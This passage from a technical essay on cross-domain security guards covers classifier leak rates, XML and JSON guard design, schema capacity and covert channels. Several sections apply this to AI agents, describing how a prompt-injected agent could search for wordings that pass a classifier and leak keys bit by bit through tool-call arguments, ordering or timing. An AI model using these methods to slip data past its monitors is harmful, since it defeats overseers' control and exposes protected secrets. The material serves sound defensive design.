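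At first the model could classify about 61 per cent of the cables with confidence. This rose to about 92 per cent after reviewers checked a sample and staff retrained the model. In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of the 2,037 declassification decisions they sampled. People needed to review only 20 per cent of the cables. A list of forbidden words is unlikely to perform nearly as well. By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

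The figure of 99.5 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, however, because hardly any of the cables were still sensitive. The department ended up declassifying 98 per cent of them, so a program that declassified everything would have been right 98 per cent of the time. A guard's owner would rather know what share of the sensitive cables got through. The model declassified 91 per cent of all cables, and reviewers disagreed with about 0.5 per cent of those decisions, which comes to roughly 0.45 per cent of all cables. The department withheld about 2 per cent. If every disagreement was a missed secret, the share missed was about

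0.45 / (2 + 0.45) ≈ 18 per cent.

This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten cables in the sample. The first check found far fewer disagreements, so the true share may be much lower. The reviewers' decisions were also an imperfect standard. In the second check, they agreed with only 58.1 per cent of the model's decisions to exempt a cable, which Stehle and colleagues traced to reviewers misreading the guidance. The model may often have been right when the reviewers were too ready to release a cable.

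The cables were also a favourable test. The State Department chose them partly because they are "uniformly structured", and most had become harmless after 25 years. Trials on other material have produced higher error rates. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 leaked diplomatic cables, about half of which carried a restricted marking. Many paragraphs began with codes such as (S) for secret. A simple program that weighs individual words classified 99 per cent of the cables correctly, but its accuracy fell to 86 per cent once the researchers had removed the codes and similar phrases. The program had relied mostly on these labels, which would be missing from a secret that somebody forgot to label.

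On the cleaned cables, BERT, an early language model, reached 89 per cent. But it caught only 86.7 per cent of the 8,387 sensitive cables, missing about 1,100. The programs that weighed words caught about the same share, and BERT did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. It may have missed some cables because the researchers gave it at most 256 word fragments of each, and half the sensitive cables were longer than 276 words. Gelbard and Hamilton attempted the harder task of separating several levels of classification in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their best model caught just over 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents.

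Newer models can follow written instructions and explain their answers. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) asked two of them which of 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House records were deliberative, meaning internal advice or opinion that an agency may withhold. At best, each model caught about 80 per cent of the deliberative sentences, and nearly half of the sentences it flagged in those runs were not deliberative. Results also depended heavily on how the models were prompted. The smaller model caught 80 per cent when given reasoning steps and difficult examples, but only 40 per cent when a second copy reviewed the first copy's answer and a third settled disagreements. The strongest models available in late 2026, which the study did not test, would probably do better.

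The US health department (HHS) is trying a newer system on public-records requests, as Robles (2026) reported on 30 November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* gives an error rate below 5 per cent but does not specify whether that means pages, documents or individual redactions. The system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages that people checked. Those items are the easier part of the job, since an identifying number, unlike an indiscreet remark, has a recognisable form. Human analysts approve every suggestion.

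In October 2026, the Pentagon announced its own trial, of an Air Force system that may eventually become the reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher whom Lawrence interviewed, thought automation could reduce mislabelling but might also spread mistakes faster. He also pointed out that an adversary can piece a secret together from separate releases. A classifier that judges one document at a time would not detect this, even if it classified each one correctly.

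### Senders who choose their wording

All these error rates are averages over texts by people who were not trying to get past a model, such as a diplomat writing in 1998. But an insider who wants to leak a secret can try several wordings, and so can an AI agent that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection, whenever a tool call allows free text.

If a classifier misses a share *m* of sensitive texts, and the sender tries *n* wordings whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

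P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a classifier misses 13 per cent of attempts, roughly BERT's rate, a sender has a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one of five attempts through, and a 94 per cent chance with twenty. A much better classifier that misses 1 per cent would let at least one of a hundred wordings through 63 per cent of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a classifier that detects one paraphrase may well detect the next, but a sender can also learn from each rejection.

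A guard can lock out anyone whose messages it keeps rejecting, but this works only if the sender has to experiment on the guard itself. Someone with a copy of the classifier, or of a similar one, can search in private and submit only wording that passes. The classifier's average error rate then hardly matters, because the sender needs only one wording that works, and very probably one exists among all possible remarks of 200 characters. Searching doesn't help when a field accepts only a list of twenty ship names, because the guard rejects every other name however many times the sender tries.

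Human reviewers are vulnerable to some of the same tricks. If an insider and an outsider have agreed that "weather fine" means a submarine has sailed, neither a person nor a model can detect the code from the text. A language model may also follow instructions in a remark that tell it to approve the remark, whereas a word list cannot follow instructions and a person would find them suspicious.

Many senders are honest, and for them a model's average detection rate is the right measure, as long as the test material resembles the real traffic. The analyst who mentioned the captain's wife was careless and would not have searched for wording that would pass. A model that missed one in eight such remarks would still prevent leaks by catching the rest before they reached a screener. The benefit would shrink if the screener began to approve whatever the model had let through.

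## MITRE's XML guard: taking a message apart and rebuilding it

If every field in a message accepts only listed values, a sender gains nothing by rewording it. A designer who wants to share more data automatically can therefore try to move it from prose into such fields. In the early 2000s, US agencies began doing something similar for other reasons when they deployed web services, which are programs that answer requests from other programs over the web. These programs exchange labelled XML records instead of pages for people to read. In 2003 and 2004, Reed and colleagues built a prototype to find out whether a guard could check the requests and replies without a human reviewer.

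### How the prototype handled a request

The services used SOAP, a convention for wrapping an XML request or reply in an envelope. The envelope can also have headers, which may hold a digital signature, routing details or almost anything else the sender wants to add.

The team adapted an earlier MITRE prototype, Guarded Sharing of Information with XML, which already had nearly 80 per cent of the functions they needed. A receiving program confirms that each request is well-formed XML, uses the expected SOAP vocabulary and has exactly one body. It then records the sender and destination, takes the document out of the body and destroys the envelope.

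A second component looks up the policy for this sender, recipient and document type. The policy lists the steps the document must go through, such as validation against a schema or applying a stylesheet, a short program that deletes or rewrites parts of an XML document. If every step succeeds, a sending program on the far side puts the document in a new envelope with no headers and delivers it to the web service. The reply goes through the same process in the other direction.

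Because only the document crosses, nobody can use the original headers to carry a secret. The designers seem to have gained this benefit partly by accident. They say they destroyed the envelope because the earlier prototype could apply a policy only to a complete XML document, so they had to extract the document first.

Rebuilding also had drawbacks. The prototype didn't pass SOAP error messages back, so a user whose request failed couldn't tell whether the guard had refused it or the network had lost it. A guard that alters a signed document also invalidates the signature, because the signature covers the exact content the sender signed. A guard that strips signatures removes proof of who submitted each database entry, which the database's owner may need.

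### One place-name service, four users

To test the design, Reed and colleagues built a gazetteer, a service that accepts a place name and returns the place's latitude, longitude and feature type. They invented four users in four security domains and gave each one different permissions:

| User | What the guard does | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | Passes the reply unchanged | Coordinates and feature type |
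| Second | Deletes the feature type | Coordinates |
| Third | Deletes the latitude and longitude | Feature type, with nothing plotted on the map |
| Fourth | Refuses access to the service | Nothing |

The gazetteer was the same for everyone. All the differences came from the guard's policies, so an administrator could change what a coalition partner received without asking the gazetteer's owner to rewrite anything.

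The demonstration showed that a guard could apply several policies to one service, but it didn't test whether those policies would keep the deleted information secret. Deleting a field protects it only if the recipient can't get the same information elsewhere. The second user could look up the coordinates on an ordinary map and probably tell whether they belonged to a town or an airfield. The third user already knew the place's name and could look for it in an atlas.

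The policies also depended on knowing who was asking. The prototype identified people by a simple username, which Reed and colleagues considered too weak for real use. Someone who passed as the first user would receive a valid reply with nothing removed.

### Schemas that were too loose

The gazetteer was easy to check because the team had designed it, but Reed and colleagues concluded that most existing schemas for web-service messages were not restrictive enough for a guard. Programmers often used tools that generated the messages automatically, and these tools produced either no schema or one too generic to be useful. The service would check whether each request contained everything the service needed. A guard can't do this because its only information about the service is the schema.

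Somebody therefore had to study the messages and write a tighter schema by hand. Each new service needed at least two schemas, one for the request and one for the reply, and almost every later change to the service would also require a change to the guard's schema. Adding a message type to the guards of the time was so complicated that the guard's developer often had to do it. Brown and colleagues' design let technicians add a format by adding a table, though somebody still had to work out the table's contents.

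Reed and colleagues cite related MITRE research indicating that schema validation alone may not be enough, and their own report gives several examples of why. A policy may link two fields, for instance by allowing coordinates only when the ship's name is on a certain list, and the XML schema language of the time couldn't express such rules. XML also allows comments almost anywhere in a document, and a schema can't restrict what they contain. A document with five tightly limited fields could therefore be valid and still include a paragraph of free text. The team recommended that guards delete all comments unless a person had reviewed them.

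They also recommended a second schema to check the sanitizing. For the third user of the gazetteer, this schema would have no latitude or longitude fields. If a faulty stylesheet left them in, the reply would be invalid and the guard would stop it. The output guard in Brown and colleagues' design did the same job when it caught the report that named SENSOR-M.

A related MITRE prototype, which handled data about military airspace, shows how sanitizing can go wrong even when each rule is correct. Under one rule, the guard had to relabel any special-operations airspace as a "no fire area" and delete its name and description. Under another, it had to delete the active hours of any zone in a broader class if the zone's name contained the word "laser". Special-operations airspaces belonged to that class, so both rules applied to some of them. But the prototype relabelled these airspaces first,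 so the second rule no longer matched them and the guard left their active hours in place. Reed and colleagues concluded that the two steps could not run independently. One remedy is to test every condition against the original document before changing any of it.

Some policies depend on more than one message. A guard may need to remember recent requests so that it releases a reply only if it matches one of them. Reed and colleagues advised designers to put a whole transaction into a single document where they could, like a purchase order, instead of spreading it over many small requests, like a shopping cart. The guard can then check the whole transaction at once.

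### Why the receiver must read what the checker read

All these checks can fail if the guard and the recipient's software interpret a message differently. Reed and colleagues point out that XML lets a writer represent a letter either directly or by a numeric code, so the same word can appear in different forms. A guard that searches for the word before decoding the text will miss some of these forms, but the recipient's software will decode them all.

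Let *c*(*m*) be the content that the checker finds in a message *m*, and *r*(*m*) the content that the receiving program finds. The guard checks *c*(*m*), but what gets out, or what takes effect, is *r*(*m*). If the guard forwards the original message, the check is sound only if

*r*(*m*) = *c*(*m*) for every message *m* that the guard passes.

This is hard to guarantee because the sender chooses *m* and can use any unusual notation the format permits. MITRE's *Formally Verified Parsers*, an entry in a catalogue of defences, lists mismatches between two parsers for the same language as a common weakness.

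A guard that rebuilds the message has an easier task. It extracts the content *v* = *c*(*m*), checks it, discards *m* and writes a new message *w*(*v*). Engineers then have to establish that the receiver reads *w*(*v*) as *v*, but only for messages written by their own program, which can use the plainest notation available. If the guard misreads a speed of 12 knots as 20, the receiver gets a false report, but still reads the same value that the guard checked.

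The writing program should use a canonical form, a single prescribed way to write each message, so that equal content has equal bytes. JSON, a notation for labelled data that many web services now use in place of XML, allows both of these records:

`{"ship": "TANKER-22", "speed": 4.50}`

`{"speed":4.5, "ship":"TANKER-22"}`

The order of the fields, the spaces and the final zero make no difference to the content. Under the rules that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out, software sorts the names, removes the spaces between elements and writes each number in one way. Both records become:

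`{"ship":"TANKER-22","speed":4.5}`

A canonical form also removes a way to hide information. A sender who can put five named fields in any order has 120 orders to choose from, and can use the choice as a code. *XML Guard Application Profiles Overview*, a white paper from the guard maker Isode, lists preventing such hidden channels as one reason to require canonical XML. Isode's profiles combine canonical XML with a schema, a ban on comments and a fixed form for Unicode characters.

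The last of these matters because Unicode has two ways to write some characters. An accented *é*, for example, can be a single character or an *e* followed by a separate accent. Rundgren and colleagues deliberately leave such characters as they are, so two names that look identical on screen can have different bytes after canonicalization. A guard can avoid the problem in most fields by accepting only unaccented letters and digits.

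Designers also have to decide which differences are harmless. A navigator may write a speed as 4.50 to show that it is accurate to two decimal places, and canonicalization erases that information. Changes to large whole numbers are more dangerous. Much software stores JSON numbers in a format that is exact only for whole numbers up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, so it reads 9,007,199,254,740,993 as 9,007,199,254,740,992. If these numbers are identifiers, two units could end up with the same one. The 64-bit identifiers that Mittrick and Moss sent through Radiant Mercury are long enough for this to happen. The usual remedy is to write such identifiers as text.

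### Complex converters and simple verifiers

Rebuilding creates a new problem for traffic from low to high. The program that takes a message apart has to read whatever an outsider sends, and if it handles a complicated format, it probably has bugs. An attacker who exploits one could take over the program meant to provide protection.

Transform-then-verify designs deal with this by splitting the work. A large converter on the outside turns each message into a much simpler format. A small verifier checks the simple version, and a program on the inside turns it back into a format the recipient can use. The designers assume that an attacker may take over the converter. Even then, the attacker can send only valid records in the simple format through the verifier, although their contents may be false.

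The software company Glasswall traces this idea to an older NCSC pattern for importing data. Its *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* explains that the company converts files in software and verifies them in chips with configurable circuits. A Deep Secure guard listed in a NATO catalogue separates its relatively complex XML software from the verifier for the same reason. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC is retiring its original import and export patterns and will gradually replace them. But the NCSC doesn't appear to be rejecting the idea, since it still describes cross-domain protection as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves.

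There is a respectable argument against letting the guard change anything. Isode's *M-Guard* describes a guard that only accepts or rejects each message, on the grounds that a guard without conversion is simpler and therefore more secure. Isode expects the sending system to know and follow the rules. If the rules require canonical form, this guard gets the main benefit of rebuilding, because it can reject any message that differs from its canonical version. Accepted messages also keep their signatures. The drawback is that somebody has to make every sending system comply, which may be impossible with old software or a foreign partner. Putting a converter in front of an accept-or-reject guard is often a reasonable compromise, and is roughly a transform-then-verify design.

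Either arrangement needs an exact description of the format. Radiant Mercury's parser used Lockheed Martin's own tables, but engineers can now use a general data description language, such as the Data Format Description Language (DFDL). Software can use one DFDL description both to read a message in an old text or binary format and to write it out again, which keeps the reading and writing code consistent. In *Smooks DFDL Filter in a Cross Domain Solution*, a post on an open-source project's blog, Claude (2021) proposes using DFDL for the filter in a guard and argues that the filter should check the meaning of complex data as well as its syntax.

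Language-theoretic security, a school of thought in computer security, generalises the point by treating a program's acceptable inputs as a formal language with a written grammar. A recogniser, a program that implements the grammar, accepts or rejects each input as a whole before any other code acts on it. Many programs instead alternate between checking part of the input and acting on it. Their real definition of an acceptable message is therefore scattered through thousands of lines of code, and nobody can confidently compare two such definitions.

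The theory also explains why simple formats deserve more trust. If a format consists of fixed fields with limited lengths, its grammar is regular, and a program can always determine whether two regular grammars accept the same messages. A format that allows unlimited nesting usually needs a context-free grammar, and no program can make that comparison for every pair of context-free grammars. The position report from SHIP-07 has a regular grammar. General JSON needs a context-free one, but a schema that fixes the fields, their order and the depth of nesting can make the grammar for a particular JSON message regular. Two checkers that accept the same messages could still extract different values from them, so the grammar must also give each message only one reading.

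DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied this approach to electronic documents in its SafeDocs programme. SafeDocs aimed to find simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions, and to give ordinary programmers tools for building verified parsers for them. A verified parser comes with a mathematical proof that it correctly implements its specification, which is much stronger evidence than a successful test on sample files. The programme also included high-assurance translators to convert existing files into the simpler subsets.

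### Repeated names in JSON

JSON is simpler than XML and has no comments, but its standard leaves some choices to each parser. Suppose a faulty program writes a ship's speed twice:

`{"speed": 12, "speed": 20}`

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard also known as RFC 8259, specifies only that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards means a strong recommendation. Many parsers report the last value, here 20. Others reject the record, and some report both values. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives such a record "unpredictable". If the guard's parser and the recipient's parser report different values, the guard will approve one speed and the recipient will act on another. Parsers may also differ in the extensions to JSON they accept and the limits they set on numbers and text.

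Even Bray did not learn until 2013 that repeated names were legal, as he admitted with some disgust in *JSON Lesson* (2013). Later that year Douglas Crockford, who wrote the original JSON specification, told a developers' mailing list that in a perfect world the recommendation would become a requirement, "but we can't" (*JSON Duplicate Keys*, 2013). He suggested that parsers should either reject repeated names or always take the last value. The 2017 standard requires neither. A reader challenged its wording on 31 October 2025, and a reviewer rejected the challenge the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025).

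The parser must reject a record that repeats a name, because a schema normally can't. Boelter (2013), in *Rejecting duplicate property names*, asked other developers how to forbid repeated names in a JSON schema because he couldn't find a way. A schema validator normally examines the data after a parser has read it, so if the parser has already discarded the first speed, the validator receives a single legal value and can't detect the duplicate.

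*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a restricted version of JSON that removes many of these choices. I-JSON forbids repeated names, and software must decode any character codes before comparing names. The order of fields has no meaning. A protocol can require receivers to reject any message that breaks the rules. Rundgren and colleagues build on I-JSON, so their canonical form has no repeated names either.

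Their scheme needs some care in a guard, because they designed it mainly for digital signatures. A program that verifies a signature can make a canonical copy, check the copy and leave the original message unchanged. If a guard did the same and then forwarded the original, the recipient would still have to interpret the sender's version. A guard that relies on canonical form should instead send the canonical version, which Rundgren and colleagues mention as an option that most signature schemes don't need.

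A guard should also reject any message containing a field it doesn't recognise, or leave that field out of the rebuilt version. Bray recommends that I-JSON protocols ignore unknown fields, so that designers can add new ones without breaking old programs. This is sensible for a final recipient, but if a guard ignores an unknown field and forwards the original message, a newer program on the other side may act on the field even though nobody has checked it.

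In the safest design, therefore, the guard parses each message once with a strict parser, copies only the approved fields into a new record, checks them and passes on a message written from that record. The guard may keep the original for investigators, as MITRE's prototype did with messages that failed, but never delivers it. An AI developer can do the same with tool calls by having a checker parse the model's call, build a new one from the approved arguments and pass that to the tool. If the checker and the tool run in the same program, the tool can use the checked record directly, which avoids a second parser that might interpret the call differently.

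This guarantee does not cover the contents of each field. Suppose a tool accepts a `query` argument and passes it to a database, which runs it as a command. The checker may have parsed the JSON perfectly, but it treats the query as a string of characters, and the database is the first program to interpret it. The developer can write a second grammar for the permitted queries, but it is usually easier to replace the argument with a few narrow ones, such as a ship's name and a date, and let ordinary software write the query.

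## Measuring how much a schema lets through

Fields for a ship's name and a date let a sender include much less information than a free-text `query`, and an engineer can calculate the difference. Costello and Simmons, who worked at MITRE, describe a method in *Measuring the Capacity of an XML Schema* (2006). They wanted a number that designers could use to compare schemas, set limits and estimate the risk of unauthorized data in valid messages.

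They treat a schema as the specification of a channel. If the schema admits the set of messages *V*, its capacity in bits is

*C* = log₂ |*V*|,

where |*V*| is the number of different messages in *V*. A schema with only one legal message has a capacity of 0 bits, and each doubling of the number of messages adds one bit.

### Counting the messages

Costello and Simmons begin with a message that has two required fields, each of which accepts a whole number from 1 to 4. The sender can choose any of 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the capacity is 4 bits. If each field accepts any digit from 0 to 9, there are 100 pairs and the capacity is 6.64 bits. They call this a 525 per cent increase, which is correct for the number of possible messages, but the capacity in bits grows by only 66 per cent. A field that accepts text of any length has infinite capacity.

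Required fields multiply the number of messages, so their capacities add:

log₂(*N*₁ × *N*₂) = log₂ *N*₁ + log₂ *N*₂.

This holds if the sender can combine any value of one field with any value of the other. An optional field with *N* values contributes log₂(*N* + 1) bits, because leaving it out is one more choice.

The same arithmetic works for a position report. Suppose that it gives latitude and longitude to the nearest minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree:

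| Field | Number of legal values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 180 × 60 = 10,800 | 13.4 |
| Longitude | 360 × 60 = 21,600 | 14.4 |
| Time of day, to the minute | 24 × 60 = 1,440 | 10.5 |
| Platform type | 32 | 5.0 |
| Whole report | about 10.7 trillion | 43.3 |

Costello and Simmons allow the 128 characters of basic ASCII, or 7 bits per character. A 60-character remark therefore adds 420 bits, almost ten times as much as the rest of the report. Restricting the remark to capital letters, digits and spaces still leaves 313 bits, while replacing it with a menu of three stock phrases leaves only 1.6 bits.

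Most 60-character strings are gibberish, so an honest officer uses only a small part of the 420 bits. But an insider can write gibberish that the recipient knows how to decode, and the schema will accept it.

Tool calls differ even more in capacity. A `set_priority` tool whose only argument is low, normal, high or urgent has a capacity of 2 bits. A `send_email` tool with a fixed recipient and a body of 2,000 ASCII characters has a capacity of 14,000 bits, so an agent would need 7,000 calls to `set_priority` to send as much information. If the body accepts any of Unicode's roughly 1.1 million possible characters, its capacity is about 40,000 bits.

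### Counting the right thing

XML lets a writer express a yes/no value as `true`, `false`, `1` or `0`. Costello and Simmons count all four forms and get 2 bits. If the guard rewrites each message in canonical form, only two forms can reach the recipient, and the value carries 1 bit.

However, Costello and Simmons count only canonical messages in their example with the numbers 1 to 4. XML Schema also accepts the number 2 with any number of leading zeros, such as `02` or `002`, so this 4-bit schema has infinite capacity if the guard forwards numbers as the sender wrote them. An evaluator should measure what a guard lets through by counting the different messages that can leave it.

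Some of the paper's rules for combining fields also give wrong totals. When a message can contain any one of several elements, the paper uses the capacity of the largest. Suppose a message contains either an empty ADVANCE element or an empty RETREAT element. Each has a capacity of 0 bits, so the rule gives 0, but the recipient learns one bit from which element arrives. For a field that accepts a value from any of several lists, the paper adds the lists' capacities, as if the sender picked a value from each. With twenty ship names and twelve port names, this gives 7.9 bits. The correct figure is 5 bits, because there are only 32 possible values.

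The paper makes a more serious error with text fields that have a length limit. Its procedure counts the possible lengths instead of the possible texts, although its table of data types correctly gives 7 bits a character. A remark of up to 60 characters has 61 possible lengths, so the procedure gives about 6 bits instead of 420. Evaluators can avoid all these errors by counting the possible messages, as the definition requires.

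### Rules that link fields

Adding the capacities of individual fields overstates the total when the value of one field limits another. Suppose a report names the ship in both its header and its body, each time from a list of twenty. Adding the two capacities gives 8.6 bits. If the names must match, only twenty combinations are possible and the capacity is 4.3 bits. If no rule requires a match, an insider can use the second name as a code.

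Reed and colleagues had found that the XML schema language of their time could not express such rules. Another MITRE team built a separate checker for them, described in *XML-Native Constraint Evaluation* (Cokus, Costello and colleagues, 2004). The team worked with Message Text Formats, a standard of about 600 military message types agreed on by more than 70 nations. Since about 1980 the standard had included rules written in a mathematical language called Structural Notation. A rule might require two fields to match, or limit how often one field appears when another has a certain value. The team had hoped to move many of these rules into XML schemas, but the schema language could not easily express common rules that linked fields in different parts of a message.

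The checker evaluates each rule as true, false or null. The result is null when the message lacks something the rule tests, and the message then passes that rule by default. This is sensible for an incomplete battlefield report but dangerous in a guard. Suppose a rule limits the position to one decimal place if the sensor is SENSOR-K. If the sensor field is optional and the sender leaves it out, the condition is null and the exact position passes. The guard's designer can prevent this by making the sensor field compulsory or by rejecting the message when the rule is null.

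Repeated fields cause further trouble. If a report lists three ships and then three sensors, the software has to compare each ship only with the sensor in the same position. Cokus and colleagues found that many rules left this unclear and that programmers had implemented them inconsistently. Military users also disagreed about what some rules meant. The team tested its method on a small set of invented rules, so the test showed that XML tools could check rules of this kind, but not that the rules in use were correct.

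A guard can now apply such rules alongside a schema. Isode's M-Guard supports Schematron, a language for writing them. But the MITRE team dealt only with rules that software can check within a single message, and left aside the harder problem of comparing several messages.

### Does more capacity mean more risk?

Costello and Simmons state as a general rule that "the higher the capacity, the larger the security risk". They support it with Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

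Ashby explains the law with a game. One player, who stands for a disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, who stands for a regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible. If no column contains the same outcome twice, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of rows / number of columns.

To hold the outcome constant, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below three. Costello and Simmons treat incoming messages as the disturbances and infer that validation becomes more complex as the variety of messages grows.

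But a guard does not meet the law's condition. When it blocks a message, nothing arrives, whatever the message was, so the column for "block" contains the same entry in every row. Ashby contrasts a tortoise's shell, which stops many kinds of blow in the same way, with a fencer, who has to meet each attack with a suitable parry. A guard that deletes every remark works like the shell, since one action deals with all 2⁴²⁰ possible remarks. Heylighen and Joslyn's Principia Cybernetica Web entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, adds a term for this kind of buffering and rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces.

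Allowing more values does not always make a field harder to check. A program can test whether a latitude exceeds 90 with one comparison, however many decimal places the latitude has. Free text is hard to check mainly because no such simple test exists for it.

A better argument for keeping capacity low is that a person can check every message the schema allows. A security officer can read all 16 messages in the 4-bit example and decide whether to allow each one. Reading all the possible position reports at one message a second would take about 340,000 years, so the officer has to trust a general rule, which may have exceptions that nobody noticed. Also, if a designer only removes legal messages from a schema, the new version cannot let through a forbidden message that the old one would have stopped. In this sense lower capacity means lower risk, unless users find another route for what they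 can no longer send.

The general rule fails when schemas cover different subjects. A 43-bit report on a merchant ship that already broadcasts its position may disclose nothing secret, while a 1-bit field can disclose that a submarine has sailed. Costello and Simmons do not claim to have tested their rule, and they call for more research on whether capacity can help estimate the probability of malicious or unauthorized data.

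### What a limit in bits guarantees

Limiting a message's capacity also limits how much it can help an outsider guess a secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure of leakage under which a leak of *ℓ* bits multiplies an outsider's chance of guessing any secret by at most 2^*ℓ*. A message cannot leak more than its capacity, so one 2-bit tool call can multiply that chance by at most four.

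A message's capacity limits how much it can disclose, but how much the disclosure matters also depends on the secret. Two leaked bits raise an outsider's chance of guessing a random 64-bit encryption key from one in 2⁶⁴ to one in 2⁶², which hardly helps. If the secret is which of four equally likely ports a ship will visit, two bits can raise the chance from 25 per cent to 100 per cent.

The guarantee is still useful because the designer does not need to know which secret the outsider wants. It also covers outsiders who would settle for an approximate answer. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a theorem showing that the same limit holds however the outsider values different guesses.

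Average leakage gives no such protection. Issa and colleagues repeat an example that shows why, applied here to a 64-bit key. Program A reveals the whole key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while program B always reveals the first nine bits. An outsider who sees the output can guess the whole key at least one time in eight with program A, but only one time in 2⁵⁵ with program B. Average leakage still ranks program A as slightly safer, at about 8.2 bits against 9 for program B. Counting the possible outputs gives the right ranking, because program A has more than 2⁶¹ and program B has only 512.

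The count can also greatly overstate what a message normally discloses. A program that returns whether a guessed password is correct has a capacity of one bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that if the password is a random 64-bit string, one answer leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no. An honest sender's position reports also disclose much less than 43 bits to someone who knows where the ship was an hour ago. The full capacity matters when the sender is an insider or a hijacked agent who can choose the message.

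Such a sender can usually send more than one message, and the messages' capacities add up. An agent can send a 64-bit key in 32 calls to `set_priority`. If each of the NSA's 1.2 million daily ship records had the capacity of the 43-bit report, together they could carry about 6.5 megabytes a day.

### Information in order and timing

Counting legal messages measures only the information in their contents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Even the bill for the service could leak a secret, because the program might choose an amount that encodes it. Lampson thought that restricting the bill's form could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate it, the customer would have to determine the bill. Similarly, a schema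 field has a capacity of 0 if it has only one legal value.

Lampson used the term "covert channels" for paths that, unlike a bill, nobody intended for communication. For example, one program can slow down a shared computer in a pattern that another program can detect. The US Defense Department later adopted a broader definition, which Gligor (1993) quotes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. It covers any channel a process can use to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

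Suppose a guard releases a batch of twenty reports, each on a different ship, and every report is valid, true and releasable. An insider who controls their order can choose among 20! arrangements. That choice can carry log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits, nearly enough for a 64-bit key. The guard can remove this channel by sorting each batch by ship name, but it then has to wait for the whole batch before sending anything.

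The timing of individual messages is harder to control. In the identifier system that Mittrick and Moss described, a guard could require every request to have identical content, so that the content carries 0 bits. But if an insider sends one request an hour and chooses the minute, the timing carries log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits an hour, enough to leak a 64-bit key in 11 hours.

Information can also leak through replies to messages travelling from low to high. The low side needs acknowledgements to determine when to resend a message, and a malicious program on the high side can encode a secret in how long it waits before replying. Isode puts no extra information in its guard's acknowledgements, but this alone does not hide the delay. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a device called the pump, which stores each message and acknowledges it before delivering it. The pump delays each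 acknowledgement by a random amount based partly on the high side's recent average response time. The low side therefore slows down when the high side is busy, but any single reply reveals little.

### Rounding and rate limits

When a guard rounds a position from four decimal places to one, the latitude and longitude each have a thousandth as many possible values, so each can carry about 10 fewer bits. Without rounding, an insider could hide 13 bits in the last two digits of both coordinates while shifting the ship's reported position by little more than a kilometre in either direction. Rounding forces the insider to falsify digits that matter more to the recipient, which somebody is more likely to notice.

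A guard can treat time in the same way. If it holds the identifier request and releases it only on the hour, the insider can no longer signal by choosing the minute. The insider can still signal by choosing whether to send a request at all, but that conveys at most one bit an hour.

The designer could add random errors or delays instead, but Issa and colleagues found that, by their measure, adding independent noise to each output generally worked less well than rounding. Independent noise also tends to average out if the sender can repeat a message. Rounding can still leak information, as when TANKER-22 revealed its latitude by crossing the boundary between two rounded values.

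Another defence is to limit the rate of messages, which Isode's guard can do. If an agent can call `set_priority` only once a minute, its arguments carry at most 0.033 bits a second. The US guidelines that Gligor discusses would have required no action against a covert channel that slow, even though the agent could use it to send a 64-bit key in 32 minutes. They advised designers to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits a second where they could, or else to reduce them to 1 bit a second or less and make their use auditable.

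Gligor argues that the limit should depend on the secret, and gives two examples. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits a second could leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, so the owner might accept it. In the other, a 64-bit key is used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak it in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) goes further, arguing that many applications should not tolerate even slow covert channels.

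Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel can be unsafe even if its long-run rate is zero. In their example, a channel takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two units for the second and four for the third, doubling each time. Its average rate falls towards zero, but it delivers the first four bits perfectly in 15 units. They therefore want designers to specify the length of secret message whose leak they can tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it may leak. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would.

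For a short key, limiting the total number of messages is therefore more useful than limiting their rate. If the agent can make only ten calls to `set_priority` while the key is in use, the arguments carry at most 20 bits, and an outsider's chance of guessing the key is still one in 2⁴⁴. This calculation leaves out the timing of the calls, which the designer has to limit separately. Gligor points out that a sender can encrypt a secret before leaking it, so investigators cannot generally tell from a log what got out.

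Either kind of limit can also hold back urgent messages. Isode warns that limiting the rate may increase the risk of denial of service, in which an attacker blocks legitimate traffic, for instance by using up the allowance with harmless messages.

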